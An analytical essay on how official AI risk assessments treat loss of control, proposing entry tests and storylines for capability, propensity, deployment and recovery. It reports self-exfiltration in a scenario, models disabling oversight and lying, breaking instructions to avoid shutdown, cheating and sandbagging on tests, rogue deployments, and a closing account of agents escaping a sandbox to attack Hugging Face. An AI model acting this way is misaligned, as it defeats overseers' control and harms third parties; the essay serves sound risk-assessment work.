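Loss of control does not happen in any of the 2023 scenarios. The closest is "Advanced AI on a knife edge", in which a company launches a system that can do almost any cognitive task. Evaluators cannot tell whether their results reflect the system's real behaviour or whether it has recognised the test and is hiding something. The scenario ends with some researchers fearing that the system could begin to improve itself uncontrollably.

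The updated version, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, goes further. During training, a leading system in its "Take-Off" scenario acquires goals of resisting human control, without its developers noticing. The United States and China are in an arms race, so people with safety concerns get little attention. Operators give the system control over critical infrastructure. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the incident looks isolated and the fix appears to work. By 2030 the system could cause severe harm but has not yet done so.

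Of the official documents, this one comes closest to a storyline. It sets out a causal sequence that includes human decisions as well as the system's behaviour. The office also states explicitly that estimating the likelihood of any scenario is outside its scope.

However, "Take-Off" also includes recession-level unemployment, a Cold War atmosphere and young people who prefer AI companions to human friends, none of which is necessary for a system to escape control. A reader who finds one of these far-fetched may dismiss the rest of the scenario. "Take-Off" is also the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, and it has the lowest score for security. Without a scenario in which equally capable systems stay under control, readers may assume that such capability leads to loss of control.

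The office's language about the worst outcomes also changed between the two editions. In 2023 it said it could not rule out an existential threat. In 2026 it lists as a key finding that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Logically, "could" adds little to "cannot rule out", but it sounds more like a warning. The office describes at length how dramatically AI advanced in the meantime, but does not explain whether those advances led it to change the wording.

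### The International AI Safety Reports

The governments at Bletchley commissioned an international assessment. Its interim edition, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, appeared in 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Both editions reported a broad consensus that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They also reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a middle group thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe.

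The description of the middle group changed from "low-likelihood" in 2024 to "modest-likelihood" in 2025. "Modest" presumably means more than "low", but neither word had a number attached, so readers cannot tell whether expert opinion changed or only the wording did. The 2026 edition calls the likelihood "uncertain", which is an improvement because it no longer implies a probability estimate when there is none.

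The 2026 edition also has a clearer reason for including loss of control. Bengio and colleagues limited its scope to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Some of these already cause documented harm, while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise", so a risk can qualify without a record of past harm. Bengio and colleagues left some subjects that the 2025 edition had covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright, to other assessments, including the UN panel's.

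The section on loss of control is the longest of the eight on individual risks, at about eight pages. Fraud and other criminal uses of AI-generated content, which have a much longer record of documented harm, get about five. The difference probably reflects how much there is to explain, but readers often take length as a sign of importance. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control under malfunctions, next to the reliability problems of current systems. This fits a misaligned system that resists its operators, but not a person who deliberately builds a system to escape control. The gradual handover of decisions to AI also overlaps with a separate section on human autonomy.

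Bengio and colleagues named capability, propensity and deployment as the conditions for loss of control. They could therefore state that the systems of the time lacked the capability without claiming to know how likely loss of control was in the long run. But a reader could easily take the finding about capability as a finding about likelihood, particularly since it is the most definite statement available.

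The gaps in the evidence differ by condition. Tests that models could less easily recognise would improve the evidence about propensity. Uncertainty about future capability will mostly shrink only with time. For passive loss of control, there is still a lack of evidence linking individual habits to effects on society as a whole.

Bengio and colleagues could have said more about the split among experts. They describe the opposing positions, but they refer only to "some" experts and don't give proportions. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI progress, and a similar exercise on loss of control might have shown how far apart the experts were, even if nobody trusted the median. A good argument against publishing such figures is that readers might repeat the median and forget the warnings, as newspapers did with the IPCC's sea-level table in 2007.

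According to the executive summary, governments commissioned the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. The report can describe the severity of loss of control but not its likelihood, so a minister would lack half of what that principle requires, and the summary does not resolve this problem.

### The UN panel's preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses loss of control in its executive summary, in its finding on AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision), and in several shorter passages on testing, security and governance, but not in a separate section. Its main statement is that the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly" as people give systems greater agency. The panel explains that current oversight does not reliably cover systems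 that hide their goals, pretend to accept their training or recognise when someone is testing them.

It also describes a feedback loop that could speed this up. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to accelerate progress. The panel concludes that this raises the likelihood of loss of control, because systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control.

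Both statements give the direction in which the risk is changing but not its current level. If the yearly chance of loss of control were one in a million, a tenfold increase would make it one in 100,000, and most governments would have more pressing problems. If it were 3%, the same increase would make it 30%. The panel may well be right that the risk is growing, but readers cannot tell from these statements how much to worry.

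Journalists and ministers are likely to repeat one sentence from the executive summary: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". That sentence alone conveys little, since engineers cannot offer that kind of guarantee for aircraft either. More usefully, the panel adds that evidence of actual violations is accumulating, and that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, though it does not report how often they did so or under what conditions.

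The panel's report does not use a defined scale of likelihood or confidence. It also does not define loss of control, which makes its statements harder to interpret. Losing control of "one or more" agents could mean that a company could not control its software assistant for an afternoon, or that humanity permanently lost the ability to govern its own affairs. Evidence that agents disobey instructions bears directly on the first possibility but only indirectly on the second.

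The General Assembly asked the panel to document disagreement as well as consensus, but the UN report records no disagreement about loss of control. It does not mention that some researchers consider a catastrophic loss of control implausible. The panel's members, who come from about 40 countries and serve in their personal capacities, affirm broad agreement without endorsing every point, so they may disagree with one another more than the text shows.

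The panel handled the economics quite differently. It cites estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, alongside a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also gives a median from a large survey of economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters. The panel shows this range even though the models behind the figures differ profoundly.

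Macroeconomics is also the first entry in the panel's list of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The other entries are:

- the labour market
- the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies
- the environment
- the AI supply chain
- the effectiveness of governance
- the effects of AI on individuals and societies

The list omits loss of control. The panel presents the list as examples, so the omission does not mean that it considers the evidence sufficient, and elsewhere it calls keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem. Still, a reader who used the list to learn what scientists do not know would be misled about loss of control. The panel could have handled it as it did in the entry on biological weapons, which explains that AI is lowering the expertise needed and that the extent of the resulting risk remains poorly understood.

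The UN panel also left out military uses of AI because the General Assembly had limited its work to non-military matters. In 2023, the Government Office for Science had named weapons among the systems that an AI model would need to control to threaten humanity's survival. The panel's mandate prevents it from examining that part of the scenario, even if better evidence becomes available.

Like Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and worked on the 2026 safety report, in their case as senior advisers. The panel cites that report when it discusses AI systems whose behaviour diverges from human goals.

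### The documents compared

| Document | How it includes loss of control | Likelihood | Confidence | Conditions named | What would change the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, discussion paper, 2023 | A section reporting opposing views | "Controversial": very low to many experts, a real possibility to many others | No rating | Disposition, ability to defeat countermeasures, control over high-impact systems | Not stated |
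| Government Office for Science, future risks, 2023 | A threat the evidence cannot rule out | Very low, according to many experts | No rating, but calls the evidence insufficient | Outpacing mitigations, control over critical systems, avoiding shutdown | Five abilities that could raise the likelihood, without agreed tests |
| Government Office for Science, scenarios, 2026 | One of five scenarios | Outside the scope | No rating | Hidden goals, deception, an arms race, control over critical systems | Not stated |
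| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | A section on an emerging risk | Uncertain, with experts divided | Reports disagreement among experts | Capability, propensity, deployment | Evidence on any of the three conditions |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026 | Part of the findings on AI agents | Rising, from an unstated level | No rating | Greater agency, inadequate oversight | Not stated |

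The column on conditions is the most consistent. The UK government, its science office and Bengio and colleagues all say that loss of control would require a system that is able to defeat human control and in a position to do so, though they divide the conditions up differently. The likelihood column is much less consistent. Each entry addresses a slightly different question, so the table cannot show whether official estimates of the risk have risen or fallen since 2023.

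### Which of the IPCC's methods the AI assessors have adopted

AI assessors now routinely include a severe outcome that nobody can quantify, which the IPCC did with sea level only after the trouble over its 2007 table. They also break the outcome down into conditions, much as the IPCC did for high warming. They have begun to publish faster than the IPCC. The safety report has appeared roughly once a year, and the UN panel plans short thematic briefs between its annual reports. Oppenheimer and colleagues had proposed something similar for climate change. The briefs named so far cover subjects such as the environment and child safety but not loss of control, although the panel can add others. The panel will present its next annual report to a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

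Official AI assessments have mostly not gone on to judge each condition for loss of control separately, as the IPCC did when it called each of its conditions for high warming unlikely or very unlikely. They usually give a clear verdict only on capability, and only for the AI systems of the time. They include examples of AI systems that deceived or disobeyed people, but make no overall judgement of how far such behaviour would carry over from the laboratory to ordinary use.

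None of the five documents in the table uses a defined scale to rate confidence in its findings on loss of control. This is odd, because rating confidence does not require a probability, and the AI assessors have already written about the evidence and the disagreement among experts. Findings on the long-run risk would almost certainly be rated low confidence, while the finding that systems in 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities might have earned a higher rating. Showing the two ratings side by side would make readers less likely to confuse the findings.

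A shared scale would also help readers compare editions. The IPCC does not always manage this, as its changing statements on the Atlantic circulation show. But successive descriptions of the likelihood of loss of control as "low", "modest" and "uncertain" appeared within two years, and a government trying to follow the science could have read them as a trend.

The IPCC also describes what would happen after a low-likelihood outcome, such as the shift in the tropical rains if the Atlantic circulation collapsed. The UN panel describes the consequences only as "catastrophic outcomes", and "Take-Off" ends while the AI system is still concealing its goals. An official preparing for loss of control would not learn from either document which services might fail first, or how anyone would know that control had been lost.

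## Choosing which outcomes to include and writing a storyline for each

Assessors first need a rule for deciding which severe outcomes to include. Most official AI assessments since 2023 do not state one. The Government Office for Science's 2023 statement that the evidence could not rule out an existential threat is too weak to serve as one.

### Why the obvious entry tests fail

Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, criticises the standard philosophical definition, under which something is possible if nobody recognises that existing knowledge excludes it. On this definition, the less people know, the more is possible. Katzav's example is a six-year-old who wonders whether the neighbour's child, also six, hacks into an offline Minecraft world every night, improves the graphics and puts everything back before anyone looks. The six-year-old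 knows too little about hacking to rule this out. Anyone who took such ideas seriously would have too many to consider and would waste effort on things that could never happen.

People know so little about future AI systems that "cannot be ruled out" is true of almost any claim about them. The phrase is informative only when someone has run a test that could have ruled the outcome out. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those results were informative because the tests would have ruled this out for a model that knew little biology. Assessors who write "cannot be ruled out" should state whether anyone has run such a test.

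The opposite rule, including only observed outcomes, is too strict. Countries with large nuclear arsenals have never fought a nuclear war with each other, but no sensible government would drop the subject from its planning for that reason.

### Possibilities shown, refuted and not yet shown

The philosopher Gregor Betz names two rules for deciding which outcomes count as possible. Under modal inductivism, scientists accept an outcome as possible only after they have shown that it is. Under modal falsificationism, they accept any outcome that someone has described until they have shown it to be impossible. Inductivists tend to understate the worst case and falsificationists to overstate it. In *Varieties of Possibility* (2009), Betz treats the choice between the rules as a dilemma, and avoids it by reporting several kinds of possibility instead of just labelling outcomes as possible.

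Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, explains that scientists "verify" a possibility by showing that the outcome is consistent with what they already know, which does not mean that it will happen. They "falsify" one by showing that the outcome is inconsistent with what they know. People have described many outcomes that nobody has verified or falsified.

Climate science has examples of each. Scientists have shown that an Antarctic ice shelf can break up within weeks, since they watched it happen to Larsen B in 2002. Betz cites work by James Hansen and colleagues arguing that the most extreme versions of a runaway greenhouse effect can be firmly excluded, so those are refuted. Ice-cliff collapse large enough to raise sea level by metres probably belongs with the possibilities not yet shown.

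"Not yet shown" describes the state of research, so assessors can use it to make a definite statement about an outcome of unknown likelihood.

Katzav thinks Betz sets too high a standard for showing that an outcome is possible. Betz's definition requires a prediction to be consistent with everything scientists know. Nobody can check a climate prediction that thoroughly, so under this definition scientists could hardly ever advise anyone. Katzav would instead ask whether the outcome is consistent with knowledge that at least roughly captures the circumstances and mechanisms at work. For example, simple models had suggested for years that carbon dioxide emissions might delay the next ice age, but on Katzav's account, scientists treated the delay as an established possibility only after more detailed climate models reproduced it.

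By that standard, full loss of control over AI is not yet an established possibility, because researchers have no roughly correct account of how future systems will behave, but it isn't excluded either. Katzav allows for partial possibilities. Some deserve attention in research but not yet in practical decisions, and for others it is unclear whether they deserve attention in practical decisions. A sceptic could reasonably put loss of control in either group, but an assessment still needs to cover it, if only to tell governments what research would settle the matter.

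Some philosophers reject this approach. Dethier (2023), in *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that the usual objections to reading climate models probabilistically justify, at most, comparing the probabilistic and possibilist approaches case by case. For loss of control, the comparison fairly clearly favors the possibilist approach, since there are no models of the outcome to read probabilistically.

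### A test between the two extremes

A workable entry test falls between "cannot be ruled out" and "has been observed". An outcome belongs in an assessment if it meets four conditions:

- Assessors can write down a causal chain that leads to it.
- Nobody has shown any link in the chain to be impossible.
- At least one link has some evidence behind it.
- The harm would be severe or irreversible.

The condition about evidence is too easy to meet. An alien invasion would meet it, because inhabited planets are a link in that chain and astronomers have found thousands of planets around other stars. The evidence therefore has to bear on a link that sceptics dispute. Sceptics about an alien invasion dispute that a civilisation exists, can reach Earth and wants to conquer it, and there is no evidence for any of these. Sceptics about loss of control dispute, among other things, whether AI systems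 would ever act against the people overseeing them, and laboratory experiments bear on that question, however imperfectly.

Severity cannot make up for a total lack of evidence. Some people feared that 5G phone networks would severely damage the health of whole populations, but the fear had no credible scientific basis. The precautionary principle favours acting against serious threats before the science is certain. To handle cases like 5G, some philosophers who defend the principle first require that a harm be minimally plausible, and only then accept weaker evidence for worse harms. Assessors can likewise check that an outcome is plausible before they consider its severity.

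Betz notes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's observation that, under deep uncertainty, where people draw the line between possible and impossible can influence a decision as much as the rule they use to decide. For example, if a minister plans for the worst case, the plan depends on which outcomes the assessors chose to include.

### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

In 2025 RAND, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. The study comes close to demonstrating this entry test, though the team didn't set out to apply it. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

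Vermeer writes that he, an engineer and a mathematician had to set aside their scepticism about AI to work on the question. They distrusted forecasts of the probability of extinction, which often fall between 0 and 10% by 2100. Instead, they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They considered only whether an AI system could cause extinction in these ways, not whether it would try.

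Extinction meant the death of practically everyone, since a few thousand survivors might eventually rebuild the population. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would not have counted as extinction by itself, because more than 800,000 would survive.

The team excluded nuclear war as a route to extinction. People are too numerous and too widely spread for explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all, even if an AI system launched every warhead in the world. Vermeer adds that the result would still be cataclysmic.

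The team could not rule out the other two scenarios. According to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk. They found that deliberate heating posed a "true extinction threat" that might refute their hypothesis, but wrote that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

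In Betz's terms, extinction by nuclear war is refuted, at least with today's arsenals, and extinction by pathogen is not yet shown. In the heating case, the team thinks it has shown that the physical outcome is possible, but nobody has shown that AI would be a necessary part of it. "Cannot rule out" is informative here because three people spent a study trying to rule it out.

The RAND team also concluded that an AI system would have to meet four requirements to succeed in any of the scenarios. It would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it were gone. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create a system that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

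*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory (2025), replied that the team should have studied AI gaining control rather than AI directly causing extinction. The group argued that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population by the group's calculation. An AI system that gained control in a comparable way, the group argued, could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

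The Dutch figure doesn't show much, since the bombing came after days of fighting against an invading army. But the criticism does identify a gap, because the RAND team tested whether AI could kill everyone directly and did not test loss of control. Its results therefore cannot justify leaving loss of control out of an assessment. The three pathways also cannot represent every pathway, and although one convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, no number of failed scenarios could have proved it. A reader who commented on the reply defended RAND because it had deliberately chosen a narrow scope. That defense is fair as long as nobody cites the study as if its scope had been wide.

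### How severe an outcome to describe

Loss of control over AI could mean anything from a week of financial losses at one company to the end of humanity, so assessors have to choose how severe a version to describe. The UK government faces this choice with every entry in its National Risk Register, its public list of the most serious risks to the country. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version after officials exclude highly unlikely variations. The Cabinet Office stresses that these scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen.

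Officials then score each scenario for likelihood and impact. In the UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, they estimate the chance of the scenario occurring within five years. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a future pandemic as catastrophic and gives it a likelihood of 5 to 25%, assuming up to half the population develops symptoms. It describes a national power outage as a low-likelihood but catastrophic risk. The register can therefore include unlikely disasters if officials think they can score them.

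The reasonable worst case stops authors from choosing the most lurid version of every risk, and it lets a government compare a flood with a cyberattack. But it deliberately leaves out the highly unlikely variations, which may matter most for a risk whose worst versions are far worse than its typical ones. In a method document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials ask for scenarios that are "challenging yet plausible", and they apparently also treat "not enough evidence to be able to assess it" as a reason to leave a risk out altogether.

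AI assessors can't adopt this method unchanged, because they don't know how likely each version of loss of control is and so can't discard the highly unlikely ones. They can instead start with a mild version, make it gradually worse, and stop when the next step would need a causal link for which nobody has any evidence or even a coherent account.

In a mild loss of control, a company cannot stop its own software agent for a few hours. In a worse version, nobody controls the system, and people could stop it only by shutting down services on which millions depend. In a still worse one, nobody could stop it at all. Extinction requires further links in the causal chain, such as the RAND team's requirement that the system could run without human maintainers. It seems sensible to build the main storyline around the version in which regaining control is extremely disruptive or impossible, and to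 treat extinction as a separate extension with its own links.

Assessors who describe a reasonable worst case also have to state that worse versions of the outcome are possible. Readers treated the upper figure in the IPCC's 2007 sea-level table as a ceiling, and they could easily do the same with a reasonable worst case.

### A storyline of active loss of control

A storyline built on the three conditions for active loss of control (capability, propensity and deployment) might read like this:

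> A developer trains a general-purpose AI system that can carry out long plans and recognise when people are testing it. During training it acquires a goal that nobody intended, and the developer's tests do not detect it. Companies and governments use the system to run services they cannot easily do without, and allow it to act without asking first. When people try to correct it, it works against them. By the time they understand what is happening, they cannot regain control, or can do so only by shutting down services that millions of people need.

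The storyline should stay about that short. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a Californian earthquake causing a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause. Adding the earthquake makes the story more persuasive but can only lower its probability, and the same is true of any detail that the outcome does not need.

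Each link then needs a claim, a statement of what would break it, and the names or positions of those who dispute it.

The capability claim is that AI systems will become able to act on their own for long periods, conceal what they are doing and withstand attempts to stop them. Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant abilities, including persuasion and deception, but experts do not agree on which combination would be enough. Assessors should therefore make a specific claim, for example that within five years a system could pursue a plan for weeks in an unfamiliar environment while people tried to stop it.

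This link would break if progress stalled first, perhaps for lack of data or energy. It would also break if systems had each ability but kept failing to combine them over long periods, or if the people defending against them improved at least as fast.

Some experts think AI will never have the necessary abilities. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* argued that language models were no longer improving as fast as they had in 2022 and 2023, citing OpenAI's disappointing GPT-4.5. That argument is now out of date. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, and leading systems now often finish tasks that take a day or more. Sceptics can still argue that completing an assigned task is much easier than holding out against determined opponents.

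**Propensity.** The claim is that some capable system will tend to use its abilities against human control. This could happen because a person directs the system to escape control or because the system is misaligned, so a critic has to rebut both possibilities.

Bengio and colleagues describe two sources of misalignment. A developer may reward something that only approximates the real aim. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

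Misalignment would not lead to loss of control if developers could reliably give systems the goals they intended, even as the systems became more capable. It would be less likely to do so if the misbehaviour researchers see in laboratories turned out to be shallow and never developed into the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. In either case, a malicious person could still direct a system to escape control unless developers could keep such people from obtaining or altering capable systems.

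Some researchers dispute the link because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour before it does harm. Bengio and colleagues themselves leave open whether today's misbehaviour is an early sign of anything worse.

**Deployment.** The claim is that people will put such a system where it can do great harm. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the importance of the processes a system touches, the resources and channels it can reach, and the actions it is allowed to take. A system that manages cloud computing has many more opportunities to do harm than a customer service chatbot.

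The link would break if organisations consistently kept unproven systems out of critical services, or required a person to approve every consequential action. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they argue that organisations will not let a system make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. Bengio and colleagues point to pressures in the other direction, since companies expect lasting advantages from early adoption and may cut safeguards that take time and money.

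**Recovery.** The three conditions explain how a system could escape control, but the definition also requires that people fail to regain it. The storyline therefore needs a further claim, that people will notice the problem too late or depend on the system too much to switch it off. Operators could regain control if they could detect the problem early, isolate the system and keep essential services running without it. Official AI assessments have given recovery much less attention than what the systems can do, although governments have long experience of restoring power grids and payment systems after failures.

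The links also affect one another. As a system becomes more capable, it may become harder to test for unwanted goals, and organisations may become more willing to trust it with important work. As with the IPCC's conditions for high warming, assessors should therefore not simply multiply the probabilities of the links together.

### A storyline of gradual handover

Active loss of control makes a good story, with something like a villain and a moment of discovery. Bengio and colleagues limit their section on loss of control to the active form, so a reader could easily conclude that people can lose control only if a system resists them.

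The gradual version doesn't require any AI system to have an unintended goal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI supplies more of both, that dependence weakens, and people may lose influence without anyone taking it from them.

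> Companies and public bodies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and usually works well. The staff who used to make those decisions leave or lose practice. Competitors and neighbouring countries do the same, so going back alone would be ruinous. After some years, important decisions no longer follow what people want, and voters, courts and regulators can't change them.

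| Claim | What would break it | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations hand important decisions to AI | Adoption stalls, or organisations take decisions back after errors | Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to take decades |
| People lose the ability to check those decisions | Training and practice keep people as good at catching errors as before | Bengio and colleagues call the step from individuals to whole societies highly speculative |
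| Going back becomes too costly | Organisations keep a working alternative and practise using it | The official AI assessments record no dispute |
| Institutions cannot correct the results | Courts or regulators end a harmful AI-run practice against the wishes of those who profit from it | Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people and institutions to stay in control |

The two storylines call for different precautions. A government worried only about active loss of control would test new models for deception and limit their permissions. Even if every model passed, the government could still be losing the staff and skills it would need to do without AI. British pandemic planning shows the danger of preparing for only one storyline. It centred on influenza before 2020, when a coronavirus pandemic struck.

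Assessors need another storyline when the evidence that would refute it differs from the evidence that would refute the existing ones. Five accounts of a misaligned system that differ only in which service it controls amount to one storyline, because all five would fail if developers solved misalignment. Readers should not treat an outcome as more credible because it has more storylines. Katzav similarly argues that climate models can all agree on a prediction without showing that it is more than possible.

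### The argument over including such outcomes at all

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most useful arguments for leaving out loss of control, although their essay is more about policy than official assessments. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people and institutions adapted. In their view, AI is a "normal" technology that people can control with familiar methods such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They also warn that policies designed to prevent an imagined catastrophe can cause harm, for example by concentrating control over AI in a few companies.

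A sceptic could add that a causal chain takes almost no effort to write, and that a government's name gives it more authority than its evidence justifies. Assessments have limited space and ministers have limited attention, and fraud and abusive images already have victims.

These objections are serious, but a storyline helps the sceptics too, because it shows exactly where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI systems sometimes pursue unintended goals and still reject the storyline, because they expect organisations to withhold dangerous permissions. Researchers can investigate this by looking at which permissions AI agents get from banks, power companies and AI developers, and how much proof of reliability these organisations require first. If organisations are as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the assessors should report that the deployment link has weakened.

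Without the links, people can do little more than compare impressions. The Existential Risk Observatory found it frustrating that the whole question "hinges on whether one thinks a particular scenario is plausible or not". Kapoor was in Bengio and colleagues' writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, but their section gives the sceptics' reasons in a single sentence and doesn't connect them to the three conditions. Recording the objections to each condition would have let readers see that some sceptics doubt the technology while others trust the people who deploy it.

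Some links cannot be checked today because nobody can test the propensities of a system that does not exist, so sceptics and their opponents may have to wait to settle that point. A determined author could also defend any storyline by inventing a new route whenever someone disproves a link. Assessors can guard against this by writing down in advance what evidence would disprove each link, and by treating any replacement route as a new storyline that has to pass the entry test.

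Assessors should also be willing to drop a storyline when someone refutes an essential link in it. The assessment should then keep a short note of what they examined and why they dropped it, much as the RAND team did with nuclear war. A minister could then see that the assessors had considered the outcome, and a later team would know which finding to recheck if circumstances changed.

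## Gathering indirect evidence and revising the storyline

Nobody has observed full loss of control, so assessors have to look for evidence about the individual links of a storyline. They will rarely find a study designed for this purpose. A test of how well a model writes software, or a company's account of a security breach, may provide evidence about only one link.

### Kinds of indirect evidence

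The most direct evidence about capability comes from testing a system on a task that the storyline requires. Bengio and colleagues report tests of the steps by which a system might copy itself to new computers. Two models did well at obtaining computing power but had mixed results on the other steps. Failure is fairly weak evidence that a system lacks a capability, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. In some experiments, models also scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A pass can also mislead if the system found a loophole in the scoring. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

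Laboratory demonstrations mainly provide evidence about propensity. Researchers build a situation in which misbehaviour would help a system reach its goal, and observe what it does. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The instruction partly invites this behaviour, so the demonstration shows that a system can behave this way but not how often it would in ordinary use. Other tests are closer to normal work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on hacking exercises. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, though cheating on an exercise is very different from resisting human control.

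Real incidents are the best source on deployment and recovery, which depend on what people do under pressure. However, nobody controlled the conditions in which they occurred, and the company involved usually holds the records and decides what outsiders may see. The evidence also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

Assessors can use trends to extend a capability finding to future systems, assuming that the trend will continue at its past rate and that they are measuring what matters.

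Theory is mostly relevant to propensity because it gives reasons why training might produce unintended goals. A theory can show that a mechanism exists without showing how strong it is or whether developers can train it away. Theory is most useful when it yields testable predictions, such as that more capable systems will exploit mistakes in their training feedback more often. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence for this prediction.

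Assessors can ask experts about any link in the storyline, including those with no data, such as whether a regulator would withdraw a failing system in time. But experts read the same few studies, so ten who agree may all be relying on one study, even if their past forecasts were accurate. Assessors can reduce this problem by asking about each link separately and asking each expert what evidence they relied on.

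### Sustained autonomous operation

The storyline of active loss of control requires an AI system that can pursue a plan for weeks while people try to stop it. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. AI agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Loss of control would also require a system to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world, and Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not do this.

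The main reason to expect this to change, given in the same passage, is that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled on average every seven months since 2019. Researchers measure length by how long a skilled person would need, so a "two-hour task" may take the AI system ten minutes.

A difference of a few months in the doubling time can move a forecast by a year or more. Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks about half an hour long. A task that takes a 40-hour working week is 80 times as long, or a little over six doublings. At seven months each, those doublings would take about 44 months, which leads to the summer of 2029. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, shortened the group's estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to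 between 4 and 4.5. At that faster rate, agents would reach week-long tasks in the first half of 2028.

Both dates may be too late. Leading systems already often finish tasks that take a person a day, which is sooner than either rate implies, although finishing tasks often is an easier standard to meet than finishing them reliably.

The trend has deeper problems as evidence about loss of control. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had used it to forecast when AI would replace human programmers, but wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". They could not tell what task length would correspond to that milestone, or whether any finite length would. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether the doubling will speed up. Assessors of loss of control are in a worse position, because the measured tasks involve no opponent. A week-long programming job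 requires planning and persistence but not overcoming opposition, so the trend supports only half of the claim.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent a month in early 2026 studying the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact their own information and could have left the exercise without anyone knowing, so the published evidence is less complete than what METR saw.

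### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that each ask an agent to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. Many of the exercises were impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 exercises, and that those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents later discussed with one another.

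OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Agents stuck on impossible exercises searched for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They also found a way onto the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

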